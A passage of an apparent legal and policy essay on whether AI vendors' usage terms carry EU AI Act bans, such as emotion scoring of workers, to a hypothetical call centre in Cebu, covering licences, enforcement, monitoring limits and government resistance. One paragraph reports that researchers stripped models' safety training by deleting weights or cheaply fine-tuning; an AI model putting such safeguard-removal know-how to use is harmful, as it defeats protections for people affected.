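The number of restricted models still grew, from about 45,000 in January 2024 to nearly 115,000 in April 2025, but permissive models multiplied faster. The 21.2% for January 2026 does not show a recovery, because it covers only the 500 most-downloaded models, not all the models on the site. PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital regulation, prefers open models whose licences do not allow unethical use.

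The January 2026 survey found permissive licences on 61.4% of those 500 models. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, and nearly all of them used Apache 2.0. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the licence nor the model card refers to it. According to the survey, Apache 2.0 leaves no legal room for such a policy because it grants broad rights without conditions on use, does not require users to accept the policy, and lists everything a person must do when redistributing the work. A developer who uses Qwen in Cebu can therefore comply with the licence without ever seeing the policy.

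Researchers have moved from Llama towards Qwen. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, among scientific papers relying on a single family of language models, Llama's share fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026, while Qwen's reached 22.0%. These figures don't cover commercial users such as call centres, and the researchers may have switched for quality or price, but the change still reduces the influence of Meta's use policy.

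Some developers have switched between licences with and without use restrictions. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion went from a RAIL licence to an open-source one and then back. DeepSeek restricted uses of its V3 model but released R1 under MIT. The Allen Institute switched its Dolma dataset from an ImpACT licence to one without use restrictions, which allowed it to release the OLMo models under Apache 2.0.

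Meta's change matters most, because Llama had been the best-known alternative to permissive licensing. On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0 (Meta, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, 2026). Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that Meta also promised an open version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2. Apache 2.0 grants its rights worldwide and contains neither Llama's list of forbidden uses nor its exclusion of European companies.

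Developers welcomed the simpler terms. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called the licence an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old". Companies that want people to build on their models are therefore under pressure to limit restrictions, since each one is a reason to choose a competitor's model. If the Manila firm bases its next product on Muse Glimmer, the Apache 2.0 licence will contain no ban on emotion scoring for it to pass on to Cebu.

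## Whether the terms bind users abroad and change what they do

OpenAI's and Microsoft's policies ban emotion scoring at work for customers everywhere, so on paper the call centre in Cebu is not allowed to use their models for it. The ban has an effect only if either a court would enforce it or the vendor can do so without one, and the operator changes its behaviour as a result.

### Accepting terms from Cebu

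The operator accepts the terms when it opens an account. Newman and Sawicki found terms attached to all 86 generative AI tools they examined. US courts generally enforce an agreement that a user accepts by clicking a button. According to Henderson and Lemley, most US courts also bind people who merely use a site, if a conspicuous link gives them reasonable notice of the terms. Users can be bound without reading the terms, and Newman and Sawicki cite an earlier study in which only 0.2% of internet users clicked through to them. Philippine law is also unlikely to prevent a contract, because it recognises agreements made electronically and generally upholds standard forms drafted by one side.

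The terms usually also specify where disputes must be heard. The terms for 70 of the 86 tools named a place, most often northern California, and 19 named one outside the United States. Newman and Sawicki cite research in which US federal courts enforced such clauses in 88% of 658 reported decisions. Vendors commonly choose the law of the same place as well. A Californian judge applying Californian contract law could therefore have to interpret a ban copied from Article 5 of the AI Act, with no duty to follow the European Commission's guidelines or to read in the Act's exceptions.

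A vendor's terms can also apply its home law to users abroad. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort et al., 2026) analysed the terms of six AI services as an EU consumer would have found them in November 2025. Five accepted that the consumer's local law applied, but DeepSeek's terms applied only Chinese law, wherever the consumer lived. A consumer in France may be able to rely on EU consumer law against such a term, but a call centre in Cebu cannot, because it is a business outside the EU.

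### Who could sue, and for how much

Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so the vendor could sue the operator but the agents could not. California lets an outsider enforce a contract if the parties made it to benefit that person. In 2019, however, the state's Supreme Court refused to let an employee use this rule to sue the company that handled her employer's payroll. The agents in Cebu would also be relying on a contract between their employer and its supplier, and the vendor probably wrote the ban mainly to protect itself. The EU's standard contractual clauses give outsiders rights because the Commission wrote those rights into the text.

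The vendor would also struggle to recover much money, because damages for breach of contract normally compensate for a loss, and a vendor still collects its fees from a customer that scores its agents' emotions. The vendor could ask a court to order the customer to stop, but closing the account would be quicker and cheaper.

An indemnity, a promise to cover the vendor's losses, could be worth more. Newman and Sawicki found that 75 of the 86 tools required one from users, and in 64 of those a breach of the terms could trigger it. More than half of the 75 indemnities covered legal claims, damages, costs and lawyers' fees. But someone has to make a claim against the vendor first. European regulators cannot fine the vendor for what happens in Cebu, and the agents there are more likely to complain about their employer than about the vendor.

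A vendor that won its case would still have to collect the money. A Philippine court treats a foreign judgment against a person as presumptive evidence of the debt, so the vendor would need to bring a second case there. Exporters who use the Commission's template for banning re-export to Russia avoid part of this trouble, because the template sets the penalty in advance and they need not prove a loss. The AI policies discussed here set no such penalty for emotion scoring.

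### Court cases since Henderson and Lemley wrote

When Henderson and Lemley finished their article in December 2024, they knew of no model creator that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms. At least two AI vendors have since sued people for misusing their models.

Microsoft filed its case that same month. It accused ten people of using stolen credentials and custom software to generate harmful content with its Azure OpenAI service, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme*. Microsoft added in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) that the group had resold access, with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* names four defendants, who were reportedly in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

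The case shows that a US vendor will pursue people abroad, but it is a poor test of vendor terms because Microsoft relied largely on US statutes against hacking, bypassing technical protections, trademark misuse and racketeering. A contract is of limited use against people who broke in with someone else's credentials.

The second case is closer to a test. On 14 July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man, Terry Harwood, alleging that he had used Grok to make child sexual abuse material in breach of its terms. xAI is apparently the first AI company to sue a user over its own model's output (Stanciuc, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, 2026). It wants damages and a permanent court order. Victims are already suing xAI over images made with Grok, and the company is relying on an indemnity to make Harwood pay if his alleged victims sue it too (Techdirt, *xAI, Which Is Being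 Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, 2026). There is no evidence that he hacked the system (Tech Brew, *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*, 2026).

A win for xAI would confirm that a vendor can use its terms against an ordinary account holder. It would be weaker evidence about Cebu, because Harwood lives in the United States and already faces criminal charges for the conduct. A clause that forbids something lawful where the user did it would be a harder case for a court.

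Henderson and Lemley's other legal objection is preemption. US copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and courts disagree about when a contract claim is. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court held that a simple two-party contract was enforceable because it was different from copyright. In 2022 another appeals court ruled against the lyrics site Genius, which had argued that Google broke its terms by copying lyrics Genius did not own. In 2024 a federal judge in California similarly rejected X's claims against a company that had scraped public posts.

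In 2026 a judge in the same Californian federal district took a different view. Reddit had sued Anthropic for allegedly scraping its users' posts to train Claude. According to Mondaq's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act*, the judge held that copyright law did not override Reddit's contract and tort claims, and returned the case to state court. The ruling does not decide whether Anthropic broke Reddit's terms, and it binds no other court, but it weakens the prediction that contract claims over uncopyrighted material will often fail. It may also help AI vendors enforce their own terms.

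These disputes were all about copying, which the emotion ban does not restrict, so preemption is a much weaker defence for the operator in Cebu than for a rival that trains on Claude's answers. The court that ruled against X in 2024 also accepted that state privacy laws fall outside copyright's scope. So for a hosted service, a court would probably treat the emotion ban as a valid promise, but the vendor has little to gain by suing.

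### Copyright in model weights

Copyright matters more once a model is available to download, because it can bind people who never agreed to the vendor's terms. If the operator gets a copy of Llama from a site that doesn't require users to accept Meta's terms, Meta may have no contract with the operator and would have to rely on copyright.

US copyright may not cover a model's weights, because it protects works by human authors and the weights come out of an automated training process. Henderson and Lemley add that the weights are probably functional, like a procedure, which copyright does not protect. They think the software that runs a model is more likely to qualify, but it is simple and users can replace it. A developer might also argue that its model stores text the developer wrote. That would be awkward for a company telling other courts that its models don't store the books and articles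 used to train them. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, there was still no settled precedent as of August 2026.

Even a secure copyright might not let the vendor enforce the emotion ban. US courts distinguish a condition on the permission to copy from an ordinary promise in a licence, and only breach of a condition supports a copyright claim. In a 2010 case about the game World of Warcraft, a federal appeals court required a link between the broken rule and the owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy. How an employer treats its staff has little to do with copying the model, so a court could well regard the ban as a promise, which binds only those who made it. A dispute over copying in Cebu would also raise Philippine copyright law.

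Whether the terms bind users therefore depends largely on whether users accept them, and people can easily get a model without doing so. Meta's official Llama pages require users to click to agree, but copies often circulate without the original licence. Henderson and Lemley found a third-party site that offered Stable Diffusion with no terms on the page.

### What a vendor can see and switch off

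A vendor that hosts its model can enforce its terms without going to court, by suspending or terminating accounts. All six services that Pandit and colleagues studied could do this to users who broke the terms, but none gave clear criteria for either penalty. All six also used automated filtering without explaining how it worked. Four offered some human involvement in decisions to suspend or terminate an account.

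But a vendor has to notice a breach before it can act, and OpenAI's emotion ban is harder to police than a ban on a type of content. A filter can recognise a sexual image from the image itself. A request to rate how irritated a speaker sounds looks the same whether the speaker is a relative in a home video or an agent in a call centre. Only the second use breaks OpenAI's rule. Microsoft bans inferring emotions from speech in any setting, so its rule is easier to apply to a single request.

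Vendors may also see less of what some customers do. Microsoft's code mentions customers Microsoft has approved for "modified content filtering and/or abuse monitoring", but doesn't give their number. If a software firm in Manila sits between the vendor and the call centre, the vendor may see only the firm's combined traffic from all its clients.

Closing an account also works only on users who cannot easily open another. *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude* (Rowe, 2026) reports that the companies Anthropic accused in February 2026 of copying Claude had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest such effort yet, in a letter described in AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). A call centre that pays by company invoice and needs a reliable service is much less likely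 to use fake accounts, so threatening to cut it off could work.

The vendor also decides when to use this power. Customers who break Microsoft's code may lose access "at Microsoft's sole discretion", and the company can change the code. Microsoft approves some customers to identify people by their faces or voices, while OpenAI approves police uses case by case. A market authority enforcing the AI Act can choose which cases to pursue too, but it cannot waive the ban for a favoured company, and the legislature writes and publishes the exceptions to Article 5. A vendor could approve one call centre in Cebu and refuse another without explaining why.

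The developer of a downloaded model cannot see how people use it. The developer may have trained the model to refuse some requests, but users can undo that training. Henderson and Lemley cite experiments in which researchers removed a model's safeguards by deleting about 3% of its weights. Other researchers removed safeguards even from ChatGPT, a hosted service, by paying less than a dollar to customise it.

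### What vendors have enforced so far

If vendors enforced the categories they took from the AI Act, some of the cases they publicise should involve those categories. The examples below mostly involve abuse, deception or competition.

| Vendor | What it did | Conduct | Does Article 5 cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Reported 52,222 account suspensions in 2026 and sued Harwood | Illegal or abusive use, especially child sexual abuse material | Yes for AI systems that make such material, since December 2026 |
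| Microsoft | Sued the group with stolen credentials | Sexual images of celebrities, among other content | Yes for AI systems that make such images, since December 2026 |
| OpenAI | Closed accounts | Covert influence campaigns, impersonating a political candidate | Not as such |
| Anthropic | Accused Chinese developers publicly | Copying Claude's abilities | No |

xAI's figure is the most precise. Techdirt quotes it from the complaint against Harwood, along with 73,604 reports to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children and at least 244 arrests. xAI had a reason to present itself as strict, since victims were suing it for being lax. The complaint doesn't divide the suspensions by the rule broken, so some may have had other causes. The overlap with Article 5 is also no sign of European influence, because the vendors' bans came first.

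In October 2025, OpenAI announced the ban that comes closest to a category in the EU's AI Act. It had banned accounts apparently linked to the Chinese government, whose users had asked ChatGPT for help with proposals to monitor social media. This resembles the surveillance that the Act's drafters worried about, but OpenAI presented it as misuse by an authoritarian state. No publicly reported ban appears to concern an employer that scored its workers' emotions.

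The lack of public cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because vendors publicise cases that make them look responsible or help them against competitors, and closing a call centre's account would do little of either. There is also no public record when a sales representative tells a prospective customer that emotion scoring is not allowed. To learn how often vendors enforce these terms, a researcher would need counts of refusals, warnings and closures for each clause, broken down by the customer's country.

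### Projects that broke the terms

The most direct evidence on what users do comes from a study of software developers' code. In *Machine Learning in the Wild*, Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for projects in 16 fields, such as healthcare and finance, that they derived from the AI Act's description of high-risk systems. They found 12,523 projects and kept the 173 that depended on a popular Hugging Face software library. By reading the code, they identified 45 projects that used a model's output to make or directly inform decisions. Of these, 36 had no step at which a person had to approve the result, including one that sent a model's output straight to a vehicle's throttle and brakes.

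They then compared each project with the terms of the models it used and found a potential violation in 25 of the 45 (56%). Some projects used several models, so the counts below add up to more than 25.

| Model family | Projects | Main term at issue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | 14 | No automation of high-stakes decisions without human review |
| Meta's Llama | 6 | No unlicensed professional practice |
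| Google's Gemini | 5 | Users should not rely on it for professional advice |
| Alibaba's Qwen | 4 | No tailored professional advice or automated decisions affecting rights |
| Google's Gemma | 2 | No unlicensed professional practice |
| DeepSeek | 1 | Users should not treat outputs as professional advice |

The GPT result matters most for the spread of regulation, because OpenAI's rule on human review resembles the AI Act's requirement of human oversight. Fourteen projects apparently ignored the rule, although OpenAI hosts the GPT models and could have closed the developers' accounts. If the rule had worked well, fewer projects should have ignored it.

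But 56% overstates how often developers broke a binding rule. The terms quoted for Gemini and DeepSeek warn users not to rely on the output but don't forbid a use. Qwen's policy may not bind people who download the model, since its licence doesn't mention the policy. A project may also have left human review to whoever runs it, which the code would not show. Arshid and colleagues call the violations "potential".

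Some developers may also have written their code under earlier terms, since the rule quoted for GPT matches the wording OpenAI used in October 2025 and some of the projects call models as old as GPT-3.5. The study reports that all the violations involved proprietary models, but its list includes Llama, Gemma and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

The sample is also narrow, covering only public projects that are written mainly in Python, use that library and have at least one popular GitHub label. Many such projects are experiments that nobody uses on real patients or customers. Some of the fields, such as blockchain and agriculture, are not high-risk categories in Annex III. Automated hiring matters most for the call centre because it is the field closest to managing staff. The search for it found 93 projects, of which one used the library and none made automated decisions. The study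 did not examine emotion inference or report where the developers lived.

Without a comparison group, the study also cannot show what effect the terms had. If there had been no terms, 35 of the 45 projects might have done what the terms prohibit, or the number might still have been 25. The study does show that many developers who publish their code for anyone to inspect do not treat these terms as a serious constraint.

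Some companies abroad do restrict themselves, at least selectively. In 2023, ByteDance's founder reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Vendors' terms commonly forbid distillation. Yet ByteDance later paid for engineers' Claude subscriptions despite Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies. It may also have barred distillation because it wanted original models for its own reasons, not because vendors' terms forbade it.

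### The call centre's options

What happens in Cebu therefore depends mostly on how the operator gets its model.

| How the operator gets the model | Has it agreed to a ban? | Can the vendor notice? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account with OpenAI or Microsoft | Yes | Sometimes | Its lawyers may stop the plan. Otherwise it continues unless the vendor notices |
| Software from a Manila firm that uses a hosted model | Only if the Manila firm passed the ban on | Rarely | It continues unless the Manila firm objects or loses its own account |
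| Llama, downloaded from Meta | Yes to Meta's policy, which does not name emotion scoring | No | It continues, perhaps after asking agents for consent |
| Muse Glimmer or Qwen under Apache 2.0 | No | No | It continues |

Suppose the operator opens a Microsoft account and Microsoft notices the scoring. Microsoft would most likely warn the operator and then suspend the account, with no lawsuit and no payment to the agents. To keep the account for its other work, the operator could stop scoring or move the scoring to a downloaded model. If it moved the scoring, Microsoft would have enforced its policy, but the agents would have gained nothing.

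An operator that switches to a downloaded model needs suitable computers, or a hosting company that doesn't object, and someone to set up the software. A small call centre might find that too much trouble for a score its managers only half trust, while a large one would manage it easily. The ban is therefore most likely to change the conduct of operators with a direct account, a cautious legal department and only mild interest in scoring emotions. If an operator does switch, only Philippine law, chiefly the Data Privacy Act, protects its agents.

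### A study that could measure the effect

Researchers could estimate how much the terms change users' conduct with a difference-in-differences design, which would compare the change among a vendor's users after it adds a clause with the change over the same period among users of a vendor that adds none. For emotion scoring, the users should be call centres in countries that do not ban the practice, and they should have no European clients, so that the AI Act does not apply to them directly.

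Let A be the number of call centres scoring emotions with the vendor that changes its terms, and B the number doing so with the other vendor. The estimated effect is:

(A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

The second bracket removes trends that affect everybody, such as managers losing faith in the scores. This works only if the two groups were moving in parallel before the change, which researchers can check with several months of earlier data.

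Switching between vendors could badly distort the estimate. Suppose each vendor starts with 100 call centres that score emotions, and 10 of each would give it up anyway. The first vendor then bans the practice, and 20 of its call centres move to the second. The first vendor's count falls from 100 to 70 and the second's rises from 100 to 110, so the formula gives −30 − 10 = −40. But the clause stopped nobody, because 180 call centres still score emotions, as many as there would have been without it. Researchers would therefore have to follow the same call centres over time, whichever vendor they use, and include those that move to downloaded models.

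OpenAI's clause covers employees' emotions but not customers', which allows an extra check. If call centres scored agents' emotions less after such a clause but scored callers' emotions no less than before, the clause would be a more convincing explanation than a general loss of interest. Microsoft's ban covers both groups, so it does not allow this check.

Vendors could run a stronger test by sending a plain reminder of the ban to a random half of their call-centre customers outside Europe and comparing the two halves. This would measure the effect of telling customers about the rule separately from the effect of catching those who break it. Vendors could test monitoring the same way, by checking a random sample of accounts more closely.

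Outside researchers cannot see vendors' logs, but they could survey call centres repeatedly or track what call-centre software companies advertise. They could also open test accounts in Manila and Berlin, submit the same actors' recordings as workplace evaluations, and note any refusals or account closures. This would show whether a vendor applies its worldwide policy equally in both cities. The test might itself break the policy, so the researchers would need the vendor's permission. A vendor that knew about the test might then behave better than usual.

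## Government resistance and the objection of legitimacy

Henderson and Lemley doubt that vendor terms change much. Other critics think the terms carry foreign rules to people who never adopted them, and want governments to stop this. Andrew Ferguson took this position in 2025 as chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

### The FTC chairman's letters

On 21 August 2025 Ferguson wrote to more than a dozen technology companies. The FTC named 14 of them, including Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Meta, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. He objected to the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, to the UK's Online Safety Act, and to a British surveillance law under which the UK had reportedly told Apple to weaken its encryption. He did not mention the AI Act.

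Ferguson describes nearly the same mechanism as Bradford. Companies save effort by "applying uniform policies across jurisdictions", so they might censor Americans even where the foreign law doesn't require it. He adds that foreign governments might be counting on this. In Bradford's account, the effect appears whether or not anybody in Brussels wants it.

Ferguson's legal basis is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. His deception argument is partly conventional. A company that promises encryption and then weakens it for a foreign government has broken a promise, and the FTC has pursued broken privacy and security promises for over two decades. He extends this reasoning to speech, arguing that Americans do not expect a company to censor them to please a foreign power, so a company that does it may deceive them, especially if it doesn't prominently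 explain why its policy changed.

The unfairness argument goes further, because disclosure might not be a defence. Ferguson suggests that merely applying a foreign legal requirement to consumers outside the jurisdiction that imposed it might be unfair. If courts accepted this, the uniform worldwide policy would itself be unlawful.

The unfairness argument may well fail. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan, in an opinion piece for IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, points out that unfairness requires a harm that the law recognises and that consumers cannot avoid. This is already hard to show in privacy cases, and probably harder for speech on a private platform, because the First Amendment restrains the US government and not foreign governments or companies. He thinks a company could stay out of trouble by treating the American market separately or by prominently disclosing how foreign rules affect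 its policies. In *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms*, Ridgway, Simon and colleagues at the law firm Skadden similarly advised clients to be cautious about applying uniform moderation and security policies to Americans.

Ferguson's defenders see his demand as modest. The RealClearMarkets opinion article *Unlike Biden's FTC, Trump's Stands Up To EU Bullies* (2025) stresses that Ferguson did not tell companies to disobey European law when serving Europeans.

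These arguments are a poor fit for an AI usage policy's ban on scoring employees' emotions. The customer is a business that accepted a stated restriction, and nobody's speech is suppressed. The disclosure argument is slightly stronger, since OpenAI's clause doesn't mention the AI Act and an American customer reading it would not learn that a European law may be the reason for it. Restrictions on what a model will write or say would be a more likely target.

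A victory for Ferguson would not necessarily change anything in Cebu either, because the FTC protects American consumers. A vendor could satisfy him by exempting the United States from the European categories and leaving them in force in the Philippines.

The letters seem to have led to little public action. Wilson Sonsini's *Consumer Protection Update* (2026), a May review of the FTC's first year under the new administration, covers online censorship but reports no case built on the foreign-law theory. It lists an inquiry, begun before the letters, into platforms that restrict users for their speech or affiliations, and an action over alleged coordination among advertising companies. In 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the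 government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The proposal shows the agency's interest in the output of AI products, but it is separate from the letters.

No vendor appears to have publicly changed its terms because of them. Ferguson asked the companies to arrange meetings with his office by 28 August, so some may have made changes privately. Microsoft continued to make its terms more uniform in 2026.

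The choice of statute is somewhat ironic, because the FTC's power to police broken promises had earlier helped it hold Facebook to a promise inspired by the GDPR.

### Laws that forbid obeying foreign law

Some governments go beyond warnings and prohibit compliance with certain foreign measures. The EU adopted its blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, in 1996, when US sanctions on Cuba and Iran began to reach European companies that did business there. It forbids people and companies in the EU to comply, directly or indirectly, with listed US measures, though the European Commission can authorise compliance if refusing would seriously damage the company. The list, which the EU updated in 2018, covers US measures against Cuba and Iran but not US export law in general.

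The leading case shows how awkward this is for a supplier. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under US sanctions, without giving a reason. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that a company may do this, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying the listed US laws, it must prove that it was not. If it fails, a court can cancel the termination, but must weigh the losses the company would suffer and may consider whether it applied for an authorisation.

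China has two such instruments, both from 2021. The commerce ministry's rules on "unjustified" foreign laws let it order people in China not to comply with a particular foreign measure, though a company may apply for an exemption. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids anyone outright to carry out, or help carry out, discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organisations, who can sue violators. US antiboycott rules, aimed mainly at the Arab League's boycott of Israel, come closest to regulating the contract clause itself, because they prohibit American companies from *agreeing* to take part in such a boycott.

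Suppose a software company in Hamburg resells a US vendor's AI service, and the vendor's terms exclude anyone under US sanctions. An Iranian bank's local branch applies for an account. If the reseller refuses because of the clause, it may breach the blocking statute, and if it accepts, it breaches its contract and could lose the service. It can:

- ask the Commission for an authorisation
- persuade the vendor to exempt cases where the clause would break local law, as loan agreements under German law commonly do
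- refuse for a genuine commercial reason, and keep records that prove it

The fourth option, which is to refuse and say nothing, is the one Telekom Deutschland tried.

Such laws are harder to apply to Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese-owned companies. The exclusion went beyond what US law required, so Anthropic could say it was applying its own policy rather than a foreign government's measure. A Chinese court might not accept the distinction, but a ruling against Anthropic would matter mainly to a company with staff or assets in China, such as a cloud provider that resells the model.

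None of these laws helps the operator in Cebu. Its vendor is not refusing it service because of sanctions, and the emotion ban doesn't clash with Philippine law, since the operator can obey both by not scoring anyone. A usage restriction conflicts with local law only where that law *requires* the forbidden use. If the Philippines made airlines monitor their pilots' faces for fatigue, for example, Microsoft's emotion ban might stop the airlines from using its models to do it. An airline would then have to find another tool, because the contract would not excuse it from the law.

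A government that wanted to keep the AI Act's categories out of its territory would need a new kind of law that stopped vendors from applying them to its residents. Ferguson was trying to do this with a consumer protection statute written for other purposes.

### A customer that refuses the limits

A government can also resist as a buyer. The clearest case is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The facts below are those the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

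US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their usage policy was already looser than the commercial one. It allowed, for example, the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two bans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording into every contract through which the Department buys AI services.

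At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth said that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the Department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide its service without restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use emergency production powers to compel it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and accused it of trying to make the Department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

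Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had relied on two statutes, and the courts disagreed. In August the Californian court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority held that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely.

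Neither side won a ruling on whether a vendor should be able to set such limits. In March the California judge had called that a public policy question outside the case, according to *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. Everyone agreed that the Department could buy from somebody else. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic* reports that it was still doing so after the August ruling and planned to finish removing Claude by 30 September. Competitors had already accepted the Department's terms, according to *When the Court Said Orwellian*, a commentary on the dispute.

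This dispute is weak evidence about the spread of European law. Anthropic's two limits did not come from the AI Act, which exempts military systems, and the customer was American. It is better evidence on whether terms matter to the customers who accept them. Anthropic could not see how the Department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. Yet the Department fought over them for months, which it had little reason to do if such clauses were worthless. It may have cared more about the principle than about any planned use, but large institutions with lawyers evidently take these clauses seriously.

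An "all lawful uses" clause also reduces a vendor's usage policy to a requirement that the customer follow its own law. It removes both the restrictions the policy imported from other jurisdictions' regulation and those the vendor devised itself.

The US government came close to making this standard for civilian agencies. On 6 March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of federal purchasing, proposed a contract clause for AI. The clause would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overridden conflicting commercial terms, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) notes that it would also have displaced sellers' terms that the government had previously accepted.

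This draft would have pushed requirements up the supply chain. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the veterans' department. The company would have had to certify that its AI supplier met the government's clause, although its only agreement with that supplier was a click-through contract it could not negotiate. The Manila software firm, by contrast, must pass a vendor's restrictions down to a call centre that may not want them.

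Sellers can also resist a government's terms. GSA extended the comment period after industry asked for more time, and its June redraft pulled back from the sweeping licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

The Dutch justice ministry had used its buying power to get stricter terms from Microsoft, whereas the Defense Department wanted fewer restrictions for itself. A big public customer can make a vendor's terms stricter or looser, depending on what it wants.

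### Rules that nobody in Cebu voted on

The Defense Department complained that a company had overruled an elected government. The usual democratic objection to the Brussels Effect is that people in the Philippines cannot vote for the European Parliament, so European legislators have no electoral reason to consider how a rule affects Filipinos. Vendor terms add a further problem, because they bind the Cebu operator to an altered version of the law that Europeans' representatives passed. OpenAI and Microsoft dropped some of the law's limits and exceptions and added bans of their own. Nobody voted for that version, and the vendor can change it again at any time.

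The strength of the legitimacy objection depends partly on what the local legislature has done. Philippine law mostly doesn't address emotion scoring, so a vendor's ban doesn't currently override any Philippine decision. If the Philippine Congress debated the practice and chose to allow it with safeguards, the ban would override that choice, at least for customers who depend on that vendor.

The best-known version of the objection on behalf of poorer countries comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology. Its funders include foundations and large technology companies. Its interests are therefore close to those of vendors that would like less European law, though that doesn't make its argument wrong. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* calls the export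 of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism" because it produces "widespread rule adoption without democratic participation by those impacted".

ITIF's argument is mainly about governments. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it judges adequate, and countries change their laws in the hope of qualifying. Kenya, for instance, modelled its 2019 data protection act heavily on the GDPR, although the African Union already had a convention on the subject. When ITIF wrote, Kenya, India and South Africa all had GDPR-style rules but no adequacy decision. Of the 16 decisions in force, only those for Argentina and Uruguay went to countries ITIF counts as the Global South. Local firms also have to pay compliance costs that they are less able to afford than their Western competitors.

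Part of the economic evidence is poor. ITIF cites a study that found restrictions on data flows cut South Africa's gross output by 9.1% and Indonesia's by 7.8% between 2013 and 2018. But the GDPR only began to apply in May 2018, so laws copied from it can explain little of a decline over those years. The point about competition is more plausible, since Google gained market share after the GDPR took effect, as one would expect if regulation favours the largest suppliers.

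ITIF's objection is stronger against vendor terms in one respect, because Kenya's parliament at least passed Kenya's act, whereas no local parliament passes a vendor's terms. It is weaker in another, because a ban on emotion scoring requires no data protection officer, paperwork or local data centre. Customers lose only the banned use, which is probably a small loss for emotion scoring. The loss could be larger for a lender in Manila that wants to assess people with no credit history from how they pay their phone bills. OpenAI's clause on social scoring is so broad that this lender would have to trust that OpenAI doesn't mean it literally.

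Almada and Radu worry that the Act's flaws would spread with it, which is a further reason for caution, even for people who share its aims.

### Replies, and what market power does to them

The simplest reply is that nobody has to accept the terms. A call centre that dislikes one vendor's policy can choose another vendor or download Muse Glimmer more easily than a citizen can leave a legal system. This is a good reply as things stand, but switching can be slow. Even the Defense Department, with other vendors waiting, needed months to remove Claude from its systems, although a call centre with one piece of software would have far less to replace. Changing models may also not help a customer who gets its software through Azure, because Microsoft's code of conduct applies to the other models there too.

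A second reply is that a company may decline to sell its product for a purpose it dislikes, much as a printer may turn down a job. Anthropic argued in its complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic Sues Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*, that its limits reflected its particular knowledge of Claude's risks, including its capacity for error. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". On that view, "lawful" is a poor test until legislatures catch up. A vendor's knowledge of its model can justify a ban on weapons the model is too unreliable to control, but it does little to explain why a Philippine employer should follow the EU's list of prohibited practices.

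This reply also turns the objection into a complaint about private power. If Microsoft banned emotion inference because it distrusted the technology, as its withdrawal of those features in 2022 suggests, then no foreign legislature is governing Cebu through Microsoft. A Philippine customer may object to Microsoft's power just as much.

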